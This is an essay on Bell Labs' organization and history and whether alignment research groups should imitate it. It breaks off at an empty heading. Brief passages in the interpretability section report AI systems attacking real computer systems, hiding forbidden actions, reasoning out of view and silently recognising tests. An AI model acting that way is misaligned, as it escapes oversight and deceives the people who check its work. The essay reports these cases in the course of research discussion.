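# Bell Labs as a model for alignment research organizations

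## What was Bell Labs, and how did it organize research?

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models and sells access to them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. The proposal that alignment organizations should copy Bell Labs instead of following the incentives of frontier labs rests on the belief that ambitious research does best when its funders shield it from short-term demands.

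Bell Labs is the usual example because it produced the transistor, the solar cell, information theory, the cellular telephone network, and the Unix operating system. The journalist Jon Gertner, in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026), counts about 30,000 patents and 11 Nobel Prizes. He also wrote *The Idea Factory* (2012), the best-known history of the Labs, which most popular discussion draws on.

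### Ownership and money

Bell Labs grew out of AT&T's need for a better way to amplify telephone signals. In 1909 AT&T's executives committed the company to a line from New York to San Francisco, as Isaacson recounts in a review of Gertner's book, but a voice signal on a wire faded long before it got that far. AT&T needed physicists to build a good amplifier, and around 1915 it gave Frank Jewett the job of finding them. He recruited several students of the physicist Robert Millikan, including Mervin Kelly, who would later run the Labs.

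On January 1, 1925, AT&T turned this research operation into a separate company, Bell Telephone Laboratories. AT&T and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, each owned half. Western Electric paid for the design of new equipment, while AT&T paid for planning the network and inventing devices for it. The first annual budget was about $12 million.

AT&T, the monopoly behind Bell Labs, controlled every stage of the telephone business. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which built it using the Labs' research. Regulators limited AT&T's earnings through rate-of-return regulation, under which a utility may charge enough to cover its costs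 plus a permitted return on its capital. A company in that position can pass much of the cost of research on to its subscribers without losing them to a cheaper rival.

John Pierce, an engineer who spent 35 years at the Labs, thought the steady support that comes from providing a service mattered a great deal. *Mervin Joe Kelly* (1975), his memoir of his former chief, contrasts it with the position of a manufacturer whose markets and revenues fluctuate. The support was not automatic. Kelly twice handed his resignation to the president of AT&T, saying that important work lacked money, and both times he got the money. Telephone subscribers also did not pay for everything. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Jon Gertner* (2012), Gertner put military work at 40 percent of the Labs' budget in some years.

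Bell Labs employed 6,000 people in 1950. A third of them were professional scientists and engineers, about 1% of all the scientists and engineers in the United States. The staff grew to about 15,000 in the late 1960s and about 25,000 in the early 1980s, when the annual budget reached $2 billion, or roughly $7 billion in today's money.

### How the Labs divided the work

Kelly became director of research in 1936 and president in 1951. In 1950 he described the Labs to the Royal Society as an example of an "institute of creative technology". He divided the technical work into three areas.

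The first area was research and what Kelly called fundamental development, which meant learning enough about a new discovery to design things with it. Kelly called this "our non-scheduled area of work", because he thought nobody could predict when a really new idea would yield a useful device. The second area was systems engineering. Its staff, about a tenth of the Labs' scientists and technical people, decided which new systems were worth building, what they should do and what they should cost. The third area, specific development, was closely scheduled. Its engineers built a laboratory model, then a preproduction model for field trials, and then prepared the final design for Western Electric to manufacture.

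Kelly kept research separate from development because he had watched other large military programs mix the two in the hope of saving time, and he believed that they had lost time instead. His example of keeping them separate was the Nike antiaircraft missile. A systems study found that the Labs had the knowledge to build it except in one area of radar technology. Researchers worked on that gap first, and the project proper began only when they had closed it.

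Most of the staff, then, were not doing basic research. Gilliam's *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* (2023) puts the share of basic researchers at between 7% and 18%, depending on the year and the manager giving the estimate. Much of the Labs' reputation for freedom comes from this minority, and from one untypical member, the mathematician Claude Shannon. The stories about him riding a unicycle down the corridors mostly date from after he published his work on information theory in 1948. Before that, Gilliam points out, Shannon worked on fire control, cryptography and efficient call routing, and was often enlisted to advise engineers.

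### How researchers found their problems

During the Depression, when most companies and universities had no money to hire, Kelly toured the country making offers to young scientists. At MIT he talked with the physicist William Shockley, telephoned New York for permission to make an offer, and wanted an answer immediately. The Labs paid better than universities. After the Second World War, Kelly found that engineering graduates knew too little physics and mathematics, so in 1948 he started a training program that the staff nicknamed "Kelly College". He also wanted administrators to manage budgets, workshops and typists so that scientists didn't have to.

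When Pierce arrived in 1936, his only instruction was to do research on vacuum tubes, the glass devices that then amplified telephone signals. "I didn't know what to do," he recalled, and he came to think that "too much freedom is horrible" for an inexperienced person. He found his way by talking to colleagues, a process he called osmosis. Some of them were working on electron multipliers, which he improved, and others needed better tubes for amplifiers, so he worked on those. Gilliam calls this arrangement a long leash and a narrow fence, meaning that managers seldom told basic researchers what to work on but expected the work to bear on the telephone system.

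Several habits kept ideas spreading among colleagues. *Potential factors in Bell Labs' intellectual progress, Pt. 1*, a set of reading notes on Gertner's book posted to an online forum, lists them as rules. Nobody could work with the door closed or refuse a colleague who asked for help, whatever the colleague's rank or department. Supervisors could guide research but not interfere with it. The notes warn that Gertner may have shaped his material into a story, and the last rule needs qualifying. Pierce remembered that Kelly expected obedience when he gave orders, and that he gave them about the direction of technical programs as well as office hours.

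Besides relying on conversation, the Labs used systems engineers to match problems to researchers. These engineers knew which parts of the telephone plant wore out, what repairs cost, and where technical limits were holding up the service. They also followed the research closely enough to see who might help. Gilliam gives an example of the kind of problem they were meant to find. One executive, a former chemist, liked to say that a new plastic sheathing for cables had saved more money than the Labs' whole research budget for the decade in which its chemists developed it. That is an insider's boast, but it explains why managers thought the systems engineers were worth employing, since researchers would have had little reason to look through a maintenance budget themselves.

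Cellular telephony, a bigger case, began in 1947, when two Bell engineers proposed covering a region with a honeycomb of small radio cells so that distant cells could reuse the same frequencies. The idea could not go far without more radio spectrum. When rumors spread in 1966 that regulators might release some, the systems engineers Dick Frenkiel and Phil Porter took up the 1947 memo and spent most of the year on the questions it had left open. These included how big a cell should be, how to split one as customers multiplied, and how to hand over a call when a car moved from one cell to the next. Large teams began to develop the hardware only after Frenkiel, Porter and a third colleague, Joel Engel, had rough answers. Trials in Chicago followed in the late 1970s.

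Pierce wrote that the design depended on good leadership. Without it, he said, research could easily drift away from the organization's purpose, the rest of the organization could ignore research, and systems engineers could lose touch with both.

### The transistor

The telephone network of the 1930s ran on vacuum tubes, which amplified signals, and relays, which were mechanical switches. Both wore out. Kelly had directed tube development from 1928 to 1934, and his group had extended the life of a telephone amplifier tube from 1,000 hours to 80,000. In the late 1930s he told Shockley that the company needed a device that could amplify and switch inside a piece of solid material, with no filament or moving parts.

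Nobody knew how to make one, and the physics was new. Shockley informally led a study group that met at the Labs' building in Manhattan on Thursdays at 4:45 p.m., fifteen minutes before quitting time. Its members, including the experimental physicist Walter Brattain, worked through textbooks a chapter a week and lectured one another on how electrons move through crystals. The cafeteria sent up tea and cookies. One member recalled this as a university custom, strange in an industrial laboratory.

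Meanwhile Russell Ohl, Jack Scaff and Henry Theurer were working on silicon, mostly because it looked useful for radio. Scaff and Theurer melted silicon powder in quartz crucibles and tested the lumps that formed as it cooled. Some lumps let current pass in only one direction, and others only in the opposite direction. Then Ohl came across a piece whose top passed current in one direction and whose bottom passed it in the other. It produced a surprisingly large voltage when he shone a bright light on it. He demonstrated it in Kelly's office, and Kelly sent for Brattain, but none of them could fully explain it. The cause turned out to be minute impurities in the silicon. Adding such impurities on purpose, which engineers call doping, became the basis of transistor manufacture.

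During the war the Labs turned to radar and other military work. Afterwards Kelly put together a team that mixed specialties, because he expected the problems of postwar electronics to need chemists, materials scientists and circuit engineers as well as physicists. John Bardeen, a theorist, had his office in Brattain's laboratory, and the two were recording data side by side in December 1947 when they saw a small piece of solid material amplify a signal. (Herbert Mataré built a similar device independently in 1948.)

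Kelly's managers did not yet call the transistor an innovation, a word they kept for something the company had manufactured and put to use on a large scale. Kelly immediately formed a fundamental development group to learn what engineers would need to know to design transistors for particular jobs, which left the scientists free to continue their research. The first transistors used germanium, a rare material that worked poorly at high temperatures. Morris Tanenbaum spent months trying to make one from silicon instead, and succeeded on March 17, 1955, using a sliver that the Labs' metallurgists had prepared for him. "It should be a cinch to make," he wrote in his notebook. Transistors went first into hearing aids, then military equipment and the telephone network, and then radios and computers.

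The first device came about ten years after Kelly asked for it, and the silicon version took nearly two decades. Throughout, Kelly could say what the device was for and how to tell whether it worked, but he could not have planned the steps that led to it, because a vital clue came from people who were melting silicon for a different purpose.

### The 1956 decree and the 1984 breakup

In January 1949 the federal government sued AT&T for monopolizing telephone equipment and asked the court to separate Western Electric from it. The Department of Defense, which relied on the Labs, lobbied to keep the Bell System whole. The case ended on January 24, 1956 in a consent decree, a settlement entered as a court judgment without a trial. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its 7,820 existing patents free to almost anyone who asked, and its later patents for a reasonable fee. It also had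 to stay out of any business other than telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the number of other companies' patents building on the freed ones rose by 17% over the next five years, with all of the increase outside the telephone equipment industry. The Labs shifted their research toward telecommunications.

The decree did not require AT&T to pay for research, though a popular version of the story says the government did. Judge Biunno went through the decree's operative terms section by section in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc.* (1981). They restricted what the companies could make, sell and buy, prescribed cost accounting for Western Electric, required the sharing of patents and technical information, and let the Justice Department inspect the books. The term closest to a research requirement only permitted experiments with new communications services. In March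 2026, a commenter on Slashdot's *What Made Bell Labs So Successful?* described an "R&D tax" of at least 1% of revenue and attributed it to the regime under which the company operated. If AT&T did reserve a fixed share of revenue for the Labs, that was its own policy.

The dates also count against the popular version, since the transistor and information theory both came at least eight years before the decree. John Mayo, a later president of the Labs, told Gertner that one could only speculate about why Kelly's generation had invested so heavily in "the unknown". Telephone companies in other countries had not done so. Regulation made it easy for AT&T to afford research whose useful results were many years off, but executives still had to choose it.

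The monopoly ended with a second settlement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) canceled the 1956 decree, separated the local telephone companies from AT&T, and ended their license contracts with AT&T and their supply contracts with Western Electric. The separation took effect in 1984. This order did require the Labs to provide research, until September 1987, to any of the local companies that ordered it.

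Gertner told Physics Today that the breakup "without question" set off the decline, because it cut the money for research and pushed AT&T into a competitive market it did not understand. He added that the industry had matured and that competition would have come anyway, much of it built on the Labs' own inventions. The decline took more than twenty years. By 2008 the Labs, by then part of the merged company Alcatel-Lucent, had a staff of 850. In Feder's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (2008), Dick Slusher, a physicist who had worked there for 41 years, recalled that the criterion for the first 30 years was "Do good physics." Researchers were later expected to see whether they could help the company, and finally to find work that outsiders would pay for. Many former researchers told Feder that basic physics at the Labs was dead. The vice president of research disagreed and said that about a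 fifth of the staff still did undirected work. Nokia owns the Labs today.

### What Gertner concludes

In *The Idea Factory*, Gertner writes that the Labs' techniques are "still worth considering today" for problems including infectious disease and climate change. Narayanamurti (2012), in a review of the book, reports that Gertner asks in the last chapter whether an age of venture capital and rich technology companies needs another Bell Labs, and that he looks for successors outside information technology, in a biology campus in Virginia and the government's clean-energy research hubs. But in an interview with Physics Today that year, Gertner called the Labs "the right model for the right era", when electronic communication was an immature industry and there was no Silicon Valley to compete for engineers. He thought the newer mixture of government, universities and companies worked quite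 well, and noted that a single dominant laboratory can waste fortunes on one mistaken bet.

Isaacson and Gertner draw different lessons from the history of Bell Labs. Isaacson concludes that sustained innovation happens when people with different skills work close together and keep running into each other. In a March 2026 Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted on Slashdot, Gertner credits Kelly with arranging such encounters but finds the "ultimate secret" in the structure of the Bell System. Researchers had a rich monopoly behind them, a huge manufacturer to build what they devised, and a working network in which to install it. The essay does not mention AI. Its advice to new companies also makes Bell Labs a weaker argument for keeping research away from commerce, because Gertner thinks the most important point may be that the research staff "knew they were working within the realm of business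 and practicality".

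## Why would alignment research need a Bell Labs?

No single well-known text argues for a Bell Labs of alignment from start to finish. Different people hold different parts of the argument, and most of them never mention Bell Labs. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The hardest alignment problems need long-horizon research, meaning research that takes people many years to turn into useful results.
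2. Companies with products to sell, and funders who give short grants, favor quick and legible results, which outsiders can easily see and judge.
3. Protected organizations, whose money and staff do not depend on near-term products, papers or grant renewals, have solved problems of this kind before.
4. So alignment needs protected organizations.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field avoids the hard problems, partly because of funding habits. The nonprofit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) wants new foundations for AI safety, arguing that testing can find failures but "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent". It cites cryptography as a precedent, since researchers there turned vague ideas about secrecy into exact definitions and then into working tools. The belief that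 protected organizations have a record of success comes from Gertner and other admirers of Bell Labs, who were writing about innovation in general.

Even if all three premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion. A success at Bell Labs shows that protection can work, but it does not show that companies or ordinary grants could not work too. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that the incentives of companies and grants push researchers away from the hard problems.

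### Hamming's talk

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who joined Bell Labs in 1946 and invented error-correcting codes there, is the most direct link between the Labs and alignment research. In March 1986 he gave a talk, *You and Your Research*, at Bell Communications Research, a company created by the breakup of AT&T to serve the local telephone companies. He wanted to explain why a few scientists do work that people remember while many others who seem just as able do not.

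Hamming ate lunch with the physicists at Bell Labs for some years, then moved to the chemists' table. He asked them, "What are the important problems of your field?" After a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on. Later he asked why they were at Bell Labs doing their work if it was not important and would not lead to anything important. They did not welcome him after that. That fall one of them, Dave McCall, told him he had thought about the question all summer and found it worthwhile, though he had not changed his research. McCall later became a department head and a member of the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming said he never heard of the others again. The story is weak evidence that the question helped, since the one man who prospered had carried on with the same research.

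Hamming thought an important problem needed a workable approach as well as large consequences. Physicists at the Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to begin, though any of these would have brought a Nobel Prize and unlimited money. "It's not the consequence that makes a problem important," he said, "it is that you have a reasonable attack." He thought great scientists kept ten or twenty important problems in mind, rather than spending twenty years on a single hard one, and dropped everything else when a new idea gave them a way to attack one.

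Hamming also said that from Friday lunch onward he discussed only large questions, such as how computers would change science. He called this Great Thoughts Time. These discussions led him to notice that about one experiment in ten at the Labs ran on a computer, and to tell the vice presidents that one day about nine in ten would. He also kept his office door open. Colleagues who closed their doors got more done in the short term, he said, but ten years later they did not quite know which problems were worth working on. He admitted he could not prove that the closed doors were the cause. His account of colleagues closing their doors also suggests that the Labs did not enforce the open-door rule that readers of Gertner's book describe.

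Much of Hamming's talk is hard to use as a case for protected organizations. He began by saying it was "not about managing research" but about how individuals do their own. He thought people were often most productive when their working conditions were bad, and he pointed to physicists at Cambridge who had done some of their best work in near-shacks. In his own case, managers at the Labs would not give him the large staff of programmers that computing then needed. This forced him to ask whether the machines could write programs themselves, and so he got into automatic programming early.

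Hamming was harsher about the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which pays eminent scholars to think and doesn't require them to teach. He thought it had "ruined more good scientists than any institution has created", judging by their work before and after they arrived. Part of his complaint was about fame, which he believed led scientists to stop working on the small problems that grow into large ones. Still, the Institute is about as protected as a research organization can be. When someone in the audience asked about young researchers' fear of taking risks, Hamming said that his own generation had gained its courage from winning the war, and that he could not recreate that situation.

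Hamming could have had all the programmers he wanted at an aircraft company on the West Coast, but he stayed at Bell Labs because the exciting people were there. His third question to the chemists makes sense only if people at the Labs could choose their problems. The talk is much better evidence for giving researchers that choice and good colleagues than for the idea that comfort and security produce great work.

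### Does alignment have a reasonable attack?

Wentworth turned Hamming's lunch questions into an exercise in *Research Hamming Questions* (2021), which he posted on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Readers set a timer for at least two minutes and write down the most important problems in their field, then do the same for a series of related questions. These include what the field would have achieved if it were perfect and what stands in the way, what nobody can yet measure, and which central concept still lacks a proper definition, as causality did before the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized it. Two of the questions concern institutions, namely whether bad incentives or poor communication keep people from the main problems, and whether the field pursues things that only look like solutions. Wentworth compares such pursuits to pica, a condition in which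 someone short of iron craves ice. He mentions Bell Labs only in a quotation from Hamming.

A researcher finishing a PhD answered the questions in the comments and listed barriers that included not knowing what agents are, what alignment means, or how to prove the right kinds of theorems. If that is roughly right, alignment lacks basic concepts as well as engineering, which would explain why someone would want to give people many years to find those concepts.

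Another commenter pointed out that alignment would not be an important problem by Hamming's definition if existing theoretical approaches, such as corrigibility (making AI systems accept correction) and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what goals and agents are), did not count as reasonable attacks. Someone replied that Hamming's scheme does not quite fit a field that has yet to agree on its basic ideas. In such a field, a researcher can pick a task that would be easy for anyone who really understood the subject, try to do it, and learn from the failure.

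That is a sensible way to look for a way to attack the problem, but it weakens the comparison with Bell Labs. When Kelly asked for a solid-state amplifier, he could at least say what it should do, whereas an alignment laboratory would be paying people to work out what to ask for.

### Alice and Bob

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth explains how researchers could drift away from hard problems without anyone deciding they should. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and each get a short grant or a place in a training program. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check its answer. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge reach the right answer.

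After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible outputs and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and his funders keep paying him. They cannot easily measure how his work affects humanity's chances of survival, but they can see his outputs.

Wentworth gives no figures, but a made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems. In each round of grants, 10% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones have results to show, and funders renew only those people's grants, even if they believe the hard problems matter most. After one round, 5 people remain on the hard problems and 40 on the easy ones. After two rounds, an average of 0.5 remain on the hard problems and 32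 on the easy ones.

The same selection can happen inside a company. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser's view of alignment rules out racing, while another's can be stretched to allow it, so the executive adopts the second. A frontier lab could therefore fund safety research generously without any of its researchers questioning its plans.

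The model does not show that Bob chose the wrong problem. Wentworth grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He also assumes that most of the field works on whatever is easiest to make progress on, though he knows many researchers would disagree. A secure salary would protect Alice from a funder who sees no output, but it would not solve her main problem, since in his story she stops because she has no idea how to proceed. Another character, Carol, glimpses the core of the same problem, sees no starting point, and turns within seconds to something easier.

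Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. Student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have brought in many fairly typical science undergraduates. He thinks the core problems need roughly the skill of a postdoctoral physicist, and he would recruit people at that level and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. His plan resembles Kelly's tours of physics departments but includes nothing like AT&T's guaranteed money.

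### What pressure looks like inside frontier labs

Former employees give some support to the claim about product companies. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, says he was "relatively well-insulated" and that there was room for research with no obvious commercial use. He suspects that staying insulated would be harder now. Another former OpenAI employee, who asked not to be named, says in the same article that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that most feedback from outside the research team was about appearances. Researchers who expected trouble getting a paper cleared wondered why they should start the project. This is one anonymous account of one company, but it explains how commercial pressure could change which problems researchers choose, even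 if no manager forbids any.

More recent complaints are about speed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who gave up his equity to resign from Anthropic in September 2026, said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). A month later the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who was recruiting for his own nonprofit, LawZero, urged researchers to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He wrote that safety efforts sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

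Hubinger's reply is the most telling of these because Hubinger was still in charge of the work. Coxon and Bengio were mainly objecting to the race itself. A company can race recklessly and still pay some people to think about distant problems, so we can't conclude from their complaints what happens to long-horizon research.

OpenAI's reorganizations are a more relevant example. In July 2023 the company created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control systems much smarter than people, gave it four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the research consultancy Arb Research, lists OpenAI's later safety teams as an alignment team, a safety systems group with units for interpretability,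 oversight and robustness, a preparedness team, and a planned team for misalignment research. Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment. OpenAI was still doing safety research, but it no longer had a team with Superalignment's deadline and reserved share of computing power.

The reviewers say they try to include early and illegible work but admit that they mostly fail, and capture "legible work on legible problems" instead. Any outsider trying to measure long-horizon research at a frontier lab will have the same difficulty.

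### Interpretability moves toward the present

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, is a better test, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both funded it as ambitious basic research. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blamed the popularity of one branch of it on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". That would mean a company with products to sell was too keen on a long-term program.

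Both companies' teams have since changed direction. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, using experiments to measure their progress. The team had already published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested.

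Anthropic's team followed a year later. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components. Over the past year, it had turned toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives several reasons. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read models' written reasoning may miss more. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. The team also wants to predict how training will shape the alignment of future models.

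Lindsey's reasons are about safety, not revenue, but some of the demand comes from the company's own products, because a lab that releases a model has to explain what the model does. After the transistor was invented, Kelly met a similar demand by forming a separate development group and leaving the scientists to their research. At Anthropic, the same team now does both kinds of work. Lindsey says the team is still studying the basic science of how models think and generalize. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey published an improved method in *Circuits Updates* for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. They presented it as the sort of preliminary result a colleague might share at a lab meeting. In 2025, Google DeepMind worked on MONA, a training method meant to stop a system from learning long-range schemes that its overseers cannot follow.

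Wentworth's model predicts a shift like this one, since researchers can show more results on near-term problems. But a sensible team might also make this shift after its long-term method disappointed and urgent problems came up. The announcements alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Researchers outside companies are in a hurry too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in any other field. Hilton, now at another nonprofit, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they cannot stand around writing papers. Such people would still be in a hurry if they had no product deadlines.

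### What the labs can offer

Frontier labs have a serious counterargument, that alignment researchers need resources and access only the labs have. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized processors and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to Transformer. University departments cannot match that, and the most capable models are usually closed to outsiders. Bengio urges people to quit but concedes that employees have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does".

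Researchers at a lab can also put a result to use quickly. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that develops methods and data for training Claude and tests the resulting models. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) gives an example from interpretability. Researchers built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed that the model sometimes recognized that it was being tested without saying so. An outside group could have invented the tool, but it would have needed Anthropic's permission to use it on an unreleased model.

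Some people give up a protected position to work at an AI company. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

Bell Labs had a manufacturer and a telephone network ready to use its results. A frontier lab looks more like Bell Labs in this respect than an independent alignment institute does, because an institute with no model of its own has nothing similar. But a job at a lab does not guarantee the access that makes it attractive. Some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics do.

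## Did its organization cause its results?

People study Bell Labs because of what it produced, which makes it hard to tell whether its habits helped. Suppose 90% of industrial laboratories had encouraged scientists to leave their doors open, and this made no difference to their results. A historian who studied only the famous laboratories would still find open doors at about 90% of them. To learn whether a habit helped, the historian would also need to know how common it was at laboratories that achieved little, and few people write books about those.

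Success may also have produced some of the Labs' habits. Distinguished visitors came to lecture partly because the Labs were already well known. Other advantages were unplanned. When the Labs cut employees' hours during the Depression, some of the younger staff used the spare time to take courses at Columbia University, usually with the physicist I. I. Rabi.

### Several explanations for one laboratory

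Talent is the simplest explanation. The physicists Kelly recruited might have done well anywhere with good equipment. Monopoly revenue must have helped too, although telephone companies abroad did not spend theirs the same way. Timing is a third possibility, since physicists were just beginning to understand how electrons behave in solids.

The other two candidates are contact with practical problems and freedom from management. *Potential factors in Bell Labs' intellectual progress, Pt. 1*, the reading notes on Gertner's book, puts more weight on the practical problems. Running cables underwater, for example, required better insulation, which took a lot of research on materials. The notes describe the work as "highly empirical, highly directed, and highly applied", with researchers usually able to tell when they were succeeding. They also list a lofty shared mission, close ties to other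 laboratories, the pairing of theorists with experimentalists, and size. These are first impressions from an author who had read only a fifth of the book, a popular history, and who admitted already believing in many of the factors.

The choice between these explanations matters to anyone founding a laboratory. In its proposal for a "Bell Labs X", the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, credits company laboratories with drawing fundamental discoveries from real-world problems. A founder who believed this would look for a company with a factory and many faults to fix, while one who believed in freedom would hire good scientists and leave them alone. The history of Bell Labs can't show which explanation is right, because in its best years the Labs had all these advantages at once.

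### Would someone else have invented the transistor?

Inventors outside Bell Labs reached some of the same results. Shockley worked out in theory how an electric field could control the current through a solid, and Julius Lilienfeld independently discovered and patented this field effect. Herbert Mataré had a point-contact transistor only a year after Bardeen and Brattain. The reading notes treat these cases as evidence against their initial assumption that the Labs succeeded through twenty years of accumulated knowledge and expertise. Perhaps ideas had leaked out through the Labs' many outside contacts, or perhaps solid-state physics was advancing quickly everywhere.

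One commenter called this "pretty big evidence against" the idea that Bell Labs had a secret for making intellectual progress, but also cited its many other inventions, including Unix, satellites, lasers and information theory, as evidence for the idea. Good timing could easily explain one invention with a close rival, but it is a less convincing explanation for a laboratory's repeated important work in several fields.

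Size and talent could explain that breadth just as well as organization could. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that the Bell System filed between 0.5% and 1% of all patents by American inventors each year in the 1970s. That is roughly in line with the Labs' share of the country's scientists and engineers in 1950. The comparison is rough because the dates differ, but it gives no sign that the Labs produced an extraordinary number of patents for their size. The results that need explaining are the few discoveries that won Nobel Prizes or started industries.

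The commenters also disagreed about the role of luck. The author was surprised by how much the transistor depended on unexpected results, such as the odd behavior of impure silicon. Another commenter replied that anyone who runs many experiments in a poorly understood field will see surprises, but most people dismiss them as noise instead of investigating. If so, an organization could make a difference by getting its researchers to investigate. Kelly's quick response to Ohl's strange piece of silicon is only one example, and nobody has counted the surprises that the Labs ignored.

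### What happened when the monopoly ended

The 1984 breakup removed part of the Labs' protection, so it is a rough test on Bell Labs itself. Watzinger and Schnitzer used a weighted combination of comparison cases to estimate how many patents Bell would have filed without the breakup. They found that Bell filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a fall of 24%, but that its number of high-impact patents did not fall. Patenting by American inventors in the fields where Bell had been active rose by 19%, or about 1,065 patents a year, compared with similar fields. Companies unrelated to Bell accounted for the increase, and inventors in these fields tried a wider range of technical approaches than before.

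These patent estimates are evidence against the view that the monopoly was essential to the Labs' best work, but they are far from decisive. Patents are a poor measure of work like information theory. The estimates cover the years up to 1990, when many researchers hired under the monopoly were still there and the Labs' long decline had only begun. AT&T also kept the Labs after the breakup and was still a very large company.

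The monopoly that funded Bell Labs also gave AT&T reasons to hold back its inventions. Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023), in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T*, point out that Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934. Company documents indicate that managers kept it from the public because they feared it would reduce demand for telephone service. Finnish customers could buy cell phones two years before Americans could, even though Bell had developed much of the technology.

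### Comparing teams

Another approach is to look for what successful research groups have in common. One informal comparison sets Bell Labs beside six others:

- the RAND Corporation, which shaped American nuclear strategy
- the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems
- Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC
- Lockheed's Skunk Works, which built spy planes
- the wartime Los Alamos Laboratory
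- the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky

All seven groups in the comparison had outstanding people, and nearly all had a clear purpose. But they were picked by hand because they had been influential, and there was no control group of failures, so the comparison doesn't show whether failed groups had these traits any less often.

The differences between the groups are more informative, because a single exception shows that a condition isn't necessary. Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs in about 30 months, with a fixed goal and a formal hierarchy. Kahneman and Tversky changed psychology and economics while working as a pair. So important research doesn't always need a long horizon or a large laboratory. But Los Alamos is a poor guide to research on undefined problems, because its physicists knew what they had to build.

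Hülseger, Anderson and Salgado avoided the problem of tiny samples in their 2009 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 104 earlier studies of innovation in workplace teams, with about 50,000 participants in total. They calculated how strongly various features of a team correlated with innovation. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in exact proportion, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

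| Feature of the team | Correlation with innovation |
|---|---|
| Shared vision | 0.49 |
| Communication with outsiders | 0.48 |
| Support for innovation | 0.47 |
| Communication within the team | 0.36 |
| Team size | 0.17 |
| Team longevity | 0.02 |

A correlation of 0.49 is large for this kind of research. Statistically, differences in vision would account for about a quarter of the differences in innovation. But almost all the information about the teams came from their own members. People on a team that has just succeeded may decide afterward that the goals were clear and the bosses supportive. Some studies also asked members to rate how innovative they were, so cheerful people could have given high marks to everything. And managers may give the most support to teams already doing well. Any of these would produce a high correlation even if vision and support had no effect.

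A team's age is less a matter of opinion, and it had almost no relationship with innovation. This is slight evidence against the idea that keeping researchers together for years is valuable in itself. It is weak evidence about protected research, because a team can stay together for years on a series of short contracts. Most of these teams were also doing ordinary work in companies, where few people were seeking fundamental scientific discoveries.

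### A closer test of protection

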